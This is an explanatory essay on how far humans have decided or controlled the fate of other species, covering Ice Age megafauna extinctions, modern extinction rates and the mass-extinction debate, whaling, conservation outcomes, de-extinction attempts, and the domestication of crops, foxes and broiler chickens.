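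The best statistical case that climate caused the decline of large animals concerns North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, roughly estimated how many people and large animals were alive at a given time from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds. To account for uncertainty in the dates, they generated many possible timelines of the finds and checked each for a relationship between the number of large animals and either temperature or the number of people. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, large animals declined when temperatures fell, but their numbers had no consistent relationship with the number of people.

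This evidence counts against the idea that more people always meant fewer mammoths. It is weaker evidence against hunting as a contributor to their decline, because dated campsites give only a rough indication of how many animals people killed, and a small population with good spears could have reduced mammoth numbers without growing. It also doesn't explain why the same kinds of animal had survived earlier cold periods.

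The evidence that hunting caused the extinctions also has gaps. According to *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*, people may have lived beside the large animals of South America for about 2,500 years before the animals' numbers fell, and the guanaco, probably the species they hunted most, still lives there. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* dates the Australian losses to about 13,500 years after people arrived, a very long delay even for slow overhunting. Nobody has found a kill site in Australia. According to *Australia's First Peoples*, one bone that archaeologists had taken as evidence of butchery was probably already a fossil when someone cut it.

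Most of these species would probably have survived without humans, although climate probably contributed more to their extinction in some places than in others. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature*, points out that even if a changing climate had weakened the animals first, humans would still be decisive if the animals would have survived without hunters, as they had in earlier warm and cold periods. Cardini assumes for the sake of argument that they would have survived.

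If hunters with stone tools were enough to cause the extinctions, people could determine whether large animals survived when the whole human population was perhaps half that of present-day London. The hunters are very unlikely to have intended to wipe the animals out, because no band could have known how many mammoths a continent held, and the extinctions deprived their descendants of a major source of food. Cardini rejects some writers' inference that humans are destructive by nature, arguing that learned habits can change much faster than inherited ones and that the abilities that let people empty a landscape of large animals also let them restore it.

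### How to measure the rate of extinction

For the last five centuries there are written records and museum specimens to count. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) compiles them in its Red List, which rates species by their risk of extinction. To compare groups of different sizes over different periods, biologists calculate extinctions per million species-years, where one species-year is one species existing for one year:

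extinction rate = (species lost × 1,000,000) ÷ (number of species × number of years)

*Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) covers 989 extinct species from the Red List, of which about 90 (9 percent) were mammals. In October 2025, IUCN also declared extinct the Christmas Island shrew (The Wildlife Society) and three Australian bandicoots (Down To Earth). It added six more mammals in July 2026 (*2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, 2026), bringing the total to roughly 100 mammal species lost since 1500. About 6,234 mammal species over 526 years gives 3.28 million species-years, so the rate is about 30 extinctions per million species-years.

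Biologists use fossils to estimate the *background rate*, the rate at which species die out in ordinary times. In *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (2011), the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues used a rate of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years for mammals. At that rate, about 6 mammal species would have died out since 1500, but the actual number is about 17 times that.

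It is more certain that the extinction rate has risen than how much it has risen. Some biologists think the true background rate is nearer 0.1, which would make the present rate 300 times the background rate. *Circling the drain* gives a multiple of 100 to 1,000 for vertebrates, based mostly on losses in the last 120 years. The recent and fossil records also cover different kinds of species. Most species lost recently lived on islands, and species with small ranges rarely leave fossils, so the background rate may miss many ordinary extinctions.

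The count of recent extinctions lags behind the actual losses because assessors wait a long time before they declare a species extinct. Most of the species added in July 2026 had died out decades earlier. The count also depends on how biologists classify species. The brush-tailed bettong, a small Australian marsupial not recorded since the 1920s, was added only after biologists separated it from a close living relative.

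A rate of 30 is about the rate at which the giant plant-eaters died out, even though it means that an average species lasts more than 30,000 years. If 46 of the 57 giant plant-eater species disappeared over 50,000 years, with 34 alive on average, their rate was about 27.

### Whether a sixth mass extinction has begun

Palaeontologists recognise five mass extinctions in the last 550 million years, each of which removed about three-quarters or more of all species. Barnosky and colleagues concluded that recent losses were serious but did not yet amount to a sixth. They then asked how long it would take to reach a sixth, and the answer depends almost entirely on what one assumes about species that are still alive.

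| Assumption for mammals | Time until three-quarters have died out |
|---|---|
| Losses continue at the average pace since 1500 | about 25,000 years |
| All critically endangered species die out within a century, and losses continue at that pace | about 1,500 years |
| All threatened species die out within a century, and losses continue at that pace | about 330 years |

The first row follows from the Red List count above, and the second and third are from Barnosky and colleagues. The third row illustrates what could happen but is a poor forecast, because many of the species IUCN lists as threatened are declining but still have thousands of individuals, and few biologists would expect all of them to be extinct in a hundred years.

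In *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* (2015), the ecologist Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues calculated that the vertebrate species lost in the previous century would have taken between 800 and 10,000 years to disappear at a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century. They concluded that a sixth mass extinction was under way. In 2023 Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich extended the argument to *genera*, groups of closely related species, and found that the loss of land vertebrate genera was "rapidly accelerating".

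Wiens and Saban replied with data on a much wider range of life. They found that 102 plant and animal genera had died out since 1500, or 0.45 percent of the 22,760 genera that IUCN had assessed. Birds and mammals accounted for 58 of them. Among ray-finned fishes, which include nearly half of all vertebrate species, only 4 genera had died out. About three-quarters of the lost genera lived only on islands. Genus extinctions were most frequent in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and the rate has fallen since. A companion study of 912 extinct species, which *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us* (2025) summarises, also found that losses peaked in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and then slowed.

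Wiens and Saban assume that the species IUCN has assessed are representative of the rest. They checked whether better-studied classes of animal had lost a larger share of their genera and found no significant link, but with only 11 classes the test could easily miss one. Recent losses may also be missing because assessors have yet to confirm them. When Wiens and Saban added 37 "possibly extinct" genera, losses still peaked around 1900, though some decades since the 1960s showed greater losses than in the original count.

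Extinctions may also have slowed because the most vulnerable island species are already gone. Sailors brought rats, cats and goats to islands whose animals had no defences against them. Most species live on the mainland, where habitat clearing is the greater threat and may take much longer to kill them off. Saban and Wiens warn against using past extinctions to predict future ones, and their warning applies to reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones.

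Estimates of how many species have already gone extinct differ by a factor of about a hundred. Popular Science's *Are we in a sixth mass extinction?* puts confirmed losses at 0.1 percent of all known species, which counts every unassessed species as a survivor. Robert Cowie and two colleagues, in *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (2022), extrapolated mainly from land snails and estimated 7.5 to 13 percent. It is reasonable to worry about snails and slugs, since they make up 28 percent of the extinct species that Wiens and Saban counted, but many of the known losses are again from islands.

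In a CNN report republished by the Texas station KVIA, Ceballos and Ehrlich defended their position by saying that thousands of species disappeared in the last century and that the trend covers all organisms, including microbes. Neither statement comes from a count. The Red List has fewer than a thousand confirmed extinctions since 1500, and hardly anyone has looked for extinctions among microbes. Cowie, quoted in The Spectator Australia (2025), objected that denying a mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen". That may be true, but the effects of denial have no bearing on how many species have died out.

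Forecasts of extinction from habitat loss need similar caution. Ecologists often use the species–area relationship, S = cAᶻ, in which S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, and c and z are constants that researchers fit to data. With a typical z of 0.25, losing 90 percent of a habitat means losing about 44 percent of its species. In *All Is Not Loss*, Ellis, Antill and Kreft (2012) applied a model of this kind to plants and found that it predicted 3 to 16 times as many losses in American states as botanists had recorded. Some of the predicted losses may still come, because trees can live for centuries in patches too small to sustain their populations. In the same study, newly arrived plant species outnumbered lost natives across about two-thirds of the land, so the typical landscape gained species even as the world lost them.

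The disagreement is mostly about the future. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (October 2025) listed 48,646 of 172,620 assessed species as threatened. If all of them died out, 28 percent of the assessed species would be gone, a terrible loss but well short of three-quarters. Both sides accept that people caused most of the extinctions since 1500, so humans have been decisive for hundreds of species, whatever the total is called.

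### Falling numbers and the Living Planet Index

A species can lose nearly all its animals without dying out. *Circling the drain* treats the loss of local populations as the real crisis, because a forest needs seed-carriers and pollinators living in it, and a few survivors in another country don't help. *Range Sizes of the World's Mammals, Birds, and Amphibians* (Beyer and Manica, 2021) estimates from habitat maps that the typical species had lost 3.6 percent of its natural range by 1850 and about 18 percent by recent times. One species in six has lost at least half. The study modelled climate and land use but not hunting, so the 1850 figure omits most of the range lost to hunters.

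The best-known measure of falling wildlife numbers is the Living Planet Index, which WWF and the Zoological Society of London publish. The 2024 edition reported an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2020 in nearly 35,000 monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, amphibians and reptiles. This figure is the average change in the size of those populations, not the share of the world's wild animals that has been lost, although many newspapers reported it that way.

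The index averages rates of change, and a population of fifty frogs can count as much as a population of a million. Suppose a lake has 100 pike and 100 perch. The pike fall to 10 and the perch rise to 190, so the lake still has 200 fish. The pike are at 0.1 of their old number and the perch at 1.9. The index uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, giving 0.44. It therefore records a decline of 56 percent in a lake that has lost no fish. (The real index also gives more weight to regions and groups with more species.)

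A geometric mean reflects the near-loss of the pike, which a total would hide, but a few collapsing populations can pull it down a long way. Brian Leung and colleagues, in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020), found that fewer than 3 percent of the populations accounted for an average decline of more than 50 percent, and that without them the average rose slightly. Those collapses are real, and conservationists need to know where they are, but a single worldwide percentage gives the false impression that most populations are collapsing.

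The trend an index shows also depends on its starting date. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s Europe's beavers and bison have each increased by more than 16,000 percent, its wolves by more than 1,800 percent and its red deer by more than 300 percent. Hunters had nearly wiped out the beaver by 1900, so an index that starts in 1970 includes its recovery but not its collapse. These increases resulted from people tolerating and protecting animals that earlier generations had hunted, which is evidence that humans can be decisive in a species' recovery as well as its decline.

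### Whaling and fishing

Until the late nineteenth century, whalers in rowing boats could rarely catch blue or fin whales, which swim fast and sink when dead. Steam-powered boats then allowed whalers to chase these species, explosive harpoons to kill them, and compressed air to keep the carcasses afloat. From the 1920s, factory ships hauled whales up a ramp in the stern and processed them at sea, so fleets no longer needed a harbour nearby. Whalers killed about 2.9 million large whales in the twentieth century.

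Antarctic blue whales fell from roughly 239,000 to about 360 by the early 1970s. Whalers would have lost money hunting only the last few hundred blue whales, but they were also hunting the more numerous fin whales and shot any blue whale they met. This is the same mechanism as in the mammoth example, where more common prey supports the hunters while the rare species disappears.

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway and Iceland have continued to hunt some whales, but catches are now a small fraction of what they were. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have recovered from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000, close to their number before whaling. Antarctic blue whales had increased to more than 2,000 by the late 1990s, still about 1 percent of the original population.

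The moratorium explains only part of the recovery. The Commission had banned the hunting of humpbacks and blue whales in the 1960s, and those species began to recover once Soviet fleets stopped killing them illegally in the 1970s. Whale oil had also lost much of its market to vegetable oils and petroleum products, so some fleets would have gone out of business even without a ban. Still, no change in the ocean itself could explain why whale numbers fell so steeply and then rose. People were decisive in both the decline and the recovery, through several decisions, some of which had nothing to do with saving whales.

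Stopping the hunt does not always work so well. The North Atlantic right whale has had legal protection since 1935, yet fewer than 400 remain, because ships hit them and fishing lines entangle them. Canada could not control how fast its northern cod recovered after it closed the fishery off Newfoundland in 1992, when the stock had fallen to about 1 percent of its earlier size. Officials at first expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted thirty-two. When the government reopened the fishery in 2024, the quota was 18,000 tonnes, compared with a catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968.

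### Whether conservation works

To find out whether conservation works, researchers have to compare places or species that received help with similar ones that did not. Penny Langhammer and colleagues, in *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024), collected 186 such studies, containing 665 comparisons. The studies covered protected areas, control of invasive species, habitat restoration and several other measures. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, the action improved the state of nature or at least slowed its decline.

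This is good evidence that humans are decisive, since each comparison gives some idea of what would have happened otherwise. It is more mixed as evidence of control, because a species that declines more slowly is still declining, and a method that fails a third of the time is not very reliable. The sample may also overstate how well conservation works, because well-funded projects are more likely to measure their results and successful ones are more likely to publish them. Some failures happened because another measure worked. In Australia, seahorses became scarcer in protected waters, probably because the protection had also helped the animals that eat them.

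Friederike Bolam and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, asked experts to judge, species by species, what would have happened without conservation. They estimated that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993. About 15 species died out in the same period. Expert judgement is weaker evidence than a comparison with places that had no conservation, but that comparison is impossible for a bird with only one remaining population.

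People can help a species recover while some of its animals are still alive. In 2025 IUCN moved the green turtle from "endangered" to "least concern" after decades in which people guarded nesting beaches and changed fishing practices so that fewer turtles drowned in nets. The European bison came much closer to extinction, with none left in the wild by the late 1920s, and today's herds descend from about a dozen zoo animals. Discover Wildlife's *European bison sees conservation success, yet 31 other species declared Extinct* reports that IUCN recorded 26 recoveries in 2020 but added 31 species to the extinct list in the same update.

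### Making and restoring species

Bringing a species back after the last one has died is much harder. Spanish and French scientists tried it with the bucardo, a subspecies of the Iberian ibex, a wild goat, that lived in the Pyrenees. The last bucardo, a female, died in 2000, but the scientists had frozen some of her skin cells. They put the nuclei of these cells into goats' eggs and placed the embryos in surrogate mothers. One kid was born alive in 2003 but died within minutes of a lung defect. Even a healthy clone would have been female, with no male bucardo to mate with.

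Cloning requires intact cells, which nobody has for animals that died out thousands of years ago. But in April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator of the Americas that disappeared with the mammoths. Its scientists read DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old. They compared it with the DNA of living grey wolves and made 20 changes to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, aiming for larger size, a heavier build and a pale coat. They then cloned the edited cells, and domestic dogs serving as surrogate mothers gave birth to three healthy pups.

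Most outside biologists did not accept that these were dire wolves. The company said the two species' DNA was 99.5 percent similar, but a wolf has about 2.4 billion letters of DNA, so the remaining half a percent is about 12 million differences. Many probably have no effect, but nobody knows which ones. IUCN's specialists on the dog family concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor an adequate substitute. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, at first replied that one can define a species by its appearance, but later agreed that the animals were grey wolves with 20 edits.

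The pups also had no dire wolves to learn from and no Ice Age prey to hunt. Restoring an extinct animal to the wild would take a population large enough to avoid inbreeding, a suitable habitat and people willing to live near the animals. *Circling the drain* dismisses de-extinction as ethically and ecologically unsound and treats extinction as irreversible on any timescale that matters to humans. Extinction may prove reversible for species whose cells have been frozen, but nobody has yet re-established an extinct species.

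Creating a new species is easier, at least in plants. Breeders made triticale, a grain now grown on millions of hectares, by crossing wheat with rye and doubling the hybrid's chromosomes to make it fertile. But they started with two existing species, and no one has designed a wild animal from scratch. People can destroy a species without understanding anything about it, as ice age hunters presumably did, but to restore one they need its genes, its habitat and often the other species it lived with.

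### Species that nobody has counted

Nearly all of this evidence is about vertebrates. IUCN has assessed at least one species in almost every genus of mammals, birds and amphibians. It has done so for 32 percent of plant genera, 10 percent of mollusc genera and only 3 percent of genera of arthropods, the largest group of animals. Discover Magazine mentions a widely cited estimate that Earth has about eight million species, most of them undescribed. If that estimate is right, the Red List covers about 2 percent of species.

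An insect can go unseen for a long time without being extinct. Biologists had long thought the Lord Howe stick insect, a large wingless species from an island east of Australia, was extinct when an expedition found a few alive on a nearby sea stack in 2001. Other insects have surely vanished before anyone named them. Long-running insect counts exist for parts of Europe and North America, and some show steep declines, but very few come from the tropics, where most insect species live.

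There is almost no data on microbial extinctions. Our World in Data notes that many fungi and single-celled organisms do not qualify for the Red List because IUCN's criteria exclude microorganisms. Wiens and Saban found no documented loss of a fungal genus, but that is weak evidence of how many have been lost. Mammoths presumably had parasites and gut microbes that lived in no other animal. If so, the people who hunted mammoths were also decisive for species that no one will ever identify. Most bacteria in soil and seawater do not depend on a single host, so there is no comparable reason to think that their survival has ever depended on people.

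## Domestication and the control of breeding

Domestication is the strongest evidence that humans can control other species. Control requires an intended result, and modern breeders have one. They choose parents to produce heavier chickens or shorter wheat, check each generation for progress, and regularly succeed. But archaeological finds suggest that deliberate breeding came late, after people had changed plants and animals for thousands of years without planning to.

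### What counts as domestication

Domestication usually means a lasting relationship in which people manage the breeding and care of a plant or animal population, and the population changes genetically as a result. It differs from taming, which changes only the behaviour of an individual animal. Most working elephants in history were tame but not domesticated, because people caught them in the wild instead of breeding them.

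Biologists and archaeologists disagree about whether a definition of domestication should mention human intentions. In *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder describes one group of scholars who see it as humans deliberately assuming "mastery" over an animal's life. Others see a relationship that benefits both sides, and a few argue that domesticated species exploited humans. *Holistic understanding of contemporary ecosystems requires integration of data* (Groom, Adriaens and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict version of the mastery view, in which people must manage every part of the life cycle, including food, shelter and reproduction. This definition includes a hen in a commercial barn but excludes a village dog that finds its own food and mates.

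Zeder defines domestication as a lasting mutual relation in which one organism gains significant influence over the reproduction and care of another. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, similarly describes it as a *mutualism*, a relation that benefits both species. One species controls how well the other survives and reproduces, and gets resources or services in return. This definition requires control but not intention, so ants that grow fungus for food also count as domesticators. The plant geneticist Charles Clement replied that domestication doesn't require control either.

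Two groups have proposed definitions of domestication that do not require human control. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, count as domestication any heritable change in a population that results from interactions with humans. They include garden weeds and city birds, and expect most life on Earth to be domesticated before long. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, call a population domestic if it has adapted to surroundings that people create and can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objected that this definition includes bed bugs but excludes racehorses, which could live wild, and broilers (chickens bred for meat), which cannot sustain their own numbers. Kohl would keep the older idea that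 domesticated populations evolve to become more useful to people.

Under Spengler and colleagues' proposed definition, calling a species domesticated shows only that humans have influenced it. Under Lord and colleagues' definition, it shows that humans are decisive, because the population would disappear without humans. Under the strictest definitions, it shows control, but only because control is part of the definition. Only the history of particular crops and animals can show whether people can get the results they want.

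### How harvesting changed cereals

The ears of wild wheat and barley break apart when they ripen and scatter their grain on the ground, which botanists call *shattering*. The ears of domestic wheat and barley stay whole until someone threshes them. A few wild plants carry mutations that keep their ears whole, but they usually leave few offspring because their seeds stay on the stalk.

Harvesting reversed this disadvantage. When people cut ripe stalks with a sickle, some of the brittle ears broke and dropped their grain, while the tough ears reached the village intact. If people then sowed part of the harvest, tough plants were more common the next year. *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* describes another way this could happen. Early rice did not ripen all at once, so people probably harvested the same plants several times. By the later harvests,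 much of the grain on brittle plants had already fallen, so a larger share of the seed saved from them came from tough plants.

Suppose 1 plant in 100 has tough ears. People collect all of its grain but only 60 percent of the grain from each brittle plant, and they sow next year's field entirely from the harvest. The share of tough plants rises from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent in the first year. Wheat and barley usually pollinate themselves, so their offspring mostly resemble their parents. If the offspring in this field do too, the share reaches 99 percent after 18 harvests. If people lose only 10 percent of the brittle grain, reaching that share takes about 87 harvests.

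Archaeologists can trace the spread of tough ears in the remains of ancient cereals. According to *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, ears that broke apart on their own left smooth scars on the stem, while threshing left rough ones. The share of rough scars at a site indicates what proportion of the plants had tough ears. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* reports that tough ears took at least two or three thousand years to become universal in cultivated wheat and barley. For rice, *New evidence for rice harvesting* gives almost five thousand years, compared with less than two centuries in simulations of sickle harvesting.

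A change that takes three thousand years implies that tough plants had an average advantage of only about 0.3 percent a year, so nobody could have noticed the change in a lifetime. The advantage may have been this small because early farmers saved seed from the first harvest instead of the last, planted close to wild stands whose pollen brought the brittle trait back, or reused old plots where grain dropped the previous year sprouted again.

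Some archaeologists still think that people domesticated crops quickly and knowingly. *When half is more than the whole* warns against a simple reading of the proportions of brittle and tough ears, which provide much of the evidence for slow domestication. How much credit early farmers deserve for tough ears depends partly on how long the change took. An observant farmer could have noticed a change that took 18 years and helped it along, but if it took three thousand years, farmers were decisive for the new kind of wheat without controlling how it developed.

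Lord and colleagues cite an analysis of ancient grains which suggests that the larger grains of domestic cereals resulted from competition between seedlings in crowded fields. A large grain gives a seedling more food to start with, so the seedling can outgrow its neighbours whether or not farmers deliberately choose large grains to get more food.

### Three routes into domestication for animals

Zeder distinguishes three routes to animal domestication, and *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) applies them to more than thirty cases.

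On the *commensal* route, animals came to live near people on their own, to feed on waste or pests. Dogs probably began this way, as wolves that followed the camps of hunter-gatherers. The least fearful wolves could get closest to the food, so they and their descendants did best near people. Dogs are the only animals that people domesticated before farming. Cats came later to hunt the mice in early grain stores, and people had taken some to Cyprus by about 11,000 years ago. Rice fields attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens. Lord and colleagues report that more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet, so the first people to live with them were not trying to create a source of meat.

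On the *prey* route, hunters gradually became herders. By about 10,000 years ago, people in the Middle East were killing mostly young male sheep, goats and cattle and letting the females live to breed. Bones from Sha'ar Hagolan, a site in Israel, suggest that people there had severely overhunted cattle and pigs before domesticating them. The hunters were presumably trying to preserve a shrinking supply of meat. Larson and Fuller argue that this route may have been as accidental as the commensal one, because each step solved an immediate problem and nobody had to plan for domestication.

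Only the *directed* route began with a plan to domesticate a new animal. People who already kept livestock set out to domesticate other species, such as donkeys and camels for transport. Larson and Fuller attribute most modern domestic animals to this route in the last few hundred years, if one counts small pets and farmed fish. All pet golden hamsters, for example, descend from one pair of siblings that came from the Syrian desert in 1930.

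Even after domestication, farmers often had little control over which animals mated. Larson and Fuller report that domestic pigs, goats, horses and donkeys kept breeding with their wild relatives over long periods. Farmers who brought pigs from the Middle East to Europe had much more control over when the pigs were slaughtered than over which animals they mated with. The pigs bred with wild boar so often that, according to Lord and colleagues, their descendants lost virtually all of their Middle Eastern ancestry.

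### The Russian fox experiment

In the 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment to test whether selecting for tameness alone could produce a domestic animal. His team reached into each captive silver fox's cage, recorded how the fox reacted, and bred only the least aggressive animals. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, reported that 18 percent of the pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation. These pups sought out people and whimpered for attention. By 1999 their share had risen to 70 to 80 percent.

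Some of the foxes also developed traits that nobody had selected for, such as patches of white fur, drooping ears, curled tails or shorter snouts. These traits are common in dogs and several other domestic animals, and biologists call the set the *domestication syndrome*. Larson and Fuller wrote in 2014 that the experiment had recreated the syndrome, producing traits that never occur in wild foxes. If tameness brings the other traits with it, early farmers could have produced spotted, floppy-eared animals just by keeping the ones that were easiest to handle.

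In 2019 Lord, Larson and two colleagues challenged this conclusion. Belyaev's foxes descended from fur-farm animals from eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and had already selected them for their coats and ease of handling. Some of the Canadian farm foxes had white patches and were friendly to people decades before Belyaev began. At least some of the supposed side effects of selecting for tameness were therefore present in his population from the start, and may have become more common through inbreeding or chance.

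The criticism weakens the case for a domestication syndrome, which other studies have also questioned, but it weakens the finding about tameness much less. Belyaev's institute also kept foxes that it did not select for tameness, and it bred another line for aggression. The lines behaved very differently under similar conditions, so the selection had worked. However, the experiment skipped what may be the hardest part of domesticating an animal, because the Canadian farmers had already gotten foxes to survive and breed in captivity.

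### How breeders predict the next generation

Breeders can often estimate how far selection will move a trait in the next generation, using what geneticists call the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

S, the *selection differential*, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole generation. h², the *heritability*, is the share of a trait's variation due to genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. R, the *response*, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

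Suppose a flock of chickens averages 2,000 grams at six weeks, and the heritability of weight is 0.4. The breeder picks parents that averaged 2,200 grams at that age, so the selection differential, S, is 200 grams. The response is 0.4 × 200, or 80 grams, so the next generation should average 2,080 grams on the same feed. The other 120 grams of the parents' advantage disappear because the parents were heavy partly for reasons their chicks do not inherit, such as a better place at the feeder.

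An improvement of 80 grams is hard to see in a single bird, but ten generations of the same selection would add 800 grams if the heritability stayed at 0.4. In practice, heritability can fall as the flock loses genetic variation. Larger flocks lose variation more slowly, which is one advantage a breeding company has over a farmer with twenty hens.

The equation does not depend on anyone's intentions, and would apply equally well if foxes ate the lighter birds and left the heavier ones to breed. Unlike a fox, a breeder can choose the trait, measure it and keep selecting in the same direction for decades. The breeder does not need to know which genes are involved, and people bred animals successfully long before anyone knew genes existed.

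However, the equation covers only the trait the breeder selects for. Many genes affect several traits, so breeding from the heaviest birds can also change their offspring's fertility or hearts. Geneticists can estimate this *correlated response* if they have measured both traits in enough related animals, but breeders may discover it only when the animals get ill.

### What breeding has done to chickens

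In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta published one of the clearest tests of modern breeding. They raised a commercial strain of broiler chicken from 2005 alongside strains from 1957 and 1978 that scientists had preserved without selecting for faster growth. All three received the same modern feed and housing, so any large difference between them had to come from their genes.

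At 56 days, the 1957 birds averaged about 0.9 kilograms, the 1978 birds 1.8 and the 2005 birds 4.2. The 2005 birds also needed about a third less feed for each kilogram they gained. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* gives 2.85 kilograms of feed for the 1957 type and 1.92 for the 2005 type. Reviews such as *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* often report that growth increased by more than 400 percent, but the weights at 56 days imply an increase of about 370 percent.

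The gain from 1957 to 2005 averages 69 grams a year. If a generation takes about a year, that is close to the 80 grams in the worked example, so ordinary selection is enough to explain it. Breeders also changed the bird's proportions. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, breast muscle makes up nearly 18 percent of a modern broiler's weight at five weeks, compared with about 9 percent in a strain unselected since the 1950s. A broiler took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now takes 5 or 6.

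This meets all the requirements for control. The breeders intended faster growth, achieved it repeatedly and have maintained it for decades. They can also predict some of the gains that remain possible. According to calculations in *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, even a broiler growing at its apparent biological maximum would reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kilograms only 1.2 days sooner than today's birds, which take about 34 days.

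This growth harms the birds' health. *Managing broiler production challenges* reports that their muscles have outgrown the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen. This can lead to *ascites*, in which strain on the heart causes fluid to build up in the abdomen, often fatally. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* states that rapid growth does not inevitably cause heart failure, but that in susceptible birds the blood vessels of the lungs may be unable to cope with such growth.

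Growth also conflicts with reproduction. The parents of broilers carry the same genes for fast growth, and they become too heavy to breed well if they eat as much as they want. Farmers therefore ration their food, which leaves many of the birds hungry for much of their lives. Breeders intended neither the hunger nor the heart trouble, and both cost farmers money, so they are failures of control in a largely successful project. Some of the harm persists because fast-growing birds are cheaper to raise. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency* estimates that a slower-growing bird, bred for better welfare and slaughtered at 56 days, would need 27 percent more feed energy.

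### Why people domesticated so few large animals

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild land mammals, excluding strict meat-eaters, as candidates for domestication. People had domesticated only 14 of them before the twentieth century. Livestock from those few species now outweigh all wild mammals many times over, but the low success rate suggests that humans cannot control whatever species they choose.

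Diamond attributed the low number to the animals' biology. A suitable animal has to eat food that people can easily supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, be reasonably good-tempered, not panic in an enclosure, and live in groups whose members will follow a leader. An animal that fails one condition may be unsuitable even if it meets all the others. Elephants grow too slowly, gazelles tend to panic when penned, and zebras become dangerous as they age.

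The strongest evidence for Diamond's explanation comes from Africa south of the Sahara, where people domesticated none of the region's 51 candidate species. Yet they readily adopted cattle, sheep and goats from elsewhere, so they had no general objection to herding. If a local antelope had been as easy to keep as a sheep, someone would probably have kept it.

Spengler and colleagues call it nonsensical to say that Africa lacked suitable animals, because wild relatives of most Eurasian livestock lived there too. Northern Africa had wild cattle and wild boar, and the donkey descends from an African wild ass, so the objection is a good one for that region. It is less convincing south of the Sahara, where Diamond found the sharpest contrast with Eurasia.

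Lord and colleagues argue that nobody has properly tested whether zebras can be domesticated. In the largest attempt, the vast majority of the animals died within a year without breeding. This shows that zebras are hard to keep, but not what would happen over thirty generations if some did breed. Wild foxes might have looked equally unpromising before farmers learned to keep them.

People may also have stopped trying to domesticate a species once they had a better alternative. Larson and Fuller report that herders in prehistoric Libya penned Barbary sheep, a wild relative of sheep and goats, but abandoned them after domestic sheep and goats arrived from Asia. With enough effort, people could therefore probably have domesticated more species than they did. Diamond is still likely to be right that some species would take much more effort than others, but his list of conditions is difficult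 to test because he drew it up after seeing which animals people had domesticated.

### Domestic animals outside human control

Farmers and owners can control breeding only among the animals they keep. Lord and colleagues report that 76 to 83 percent of all dogs live outside direct human control. Pigs, cats, goats, horses and donkeys also have large free-living populations, many of which have maintained their numbers despite culling or sterilisation. An estimate from 2000 put the damage done by free-living pigs in the United States at $800 million a year. Crops such as rye, barley and alfalfa also escape cultivation and grow as weeds.

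Many of these animals still depend on people, even though nobody manages them. In a study covering about 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, automatic cameras photographed cats only at farms still in use. Lord and colleagues found no self-sustaining cat populations away from people anywhere in the species' original range. In Australia, however, where cats have fewer competitors, they live and breed even in the remote Gibson Desert. Dingoes, whose ancestors were domestic dogs, have gone further and evolved to live without people, a process biologists call *feralisation*.

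The animals that breeders have changed most are usually the least likely to become feral. An escaped broiler chicken would probably starve or be eaten by a fox, and some dog breeds rarely produce healthy pups without a vet. Intensive breeding can therefore make animals easier to control by making them more helpless. Village dogs can still find their own food and mates, which is largely why city governments struggle to limit their numbers.

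### Whether wheat domesticated humans

Some writers reverse the usual account of humans domesticating plants. In *Sapiens*, Harari argues that wheat domesticated humans. In *The Botany of Desire* (2001), the journalist Michael Pollan suggests that one could equally see farming as something the grasses did to people to defeat the trees. Spengler and colleagues trace the idea to the archaeologist David Rindos, and also write that maize, wheat and soya beans have "manipulated humans into changing nearly every ecosystem on Earth".

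The argument starts from the claim that, judged only by numbers and comfort, wheat did very well out of domestication while early farmers did badly. Twelve thousand years ago wheat was a wild grass of the Middle East, and it now covers more than two million square kilometres. The people who grew it had to clear stones, pull weeds and guard the harvest. Lord and colleagues note that farming worsened people's teeth and left them short of some vitamins and minerals, while livestock gave them new diseases. Measles, for instance, probably came from a cattle virus.

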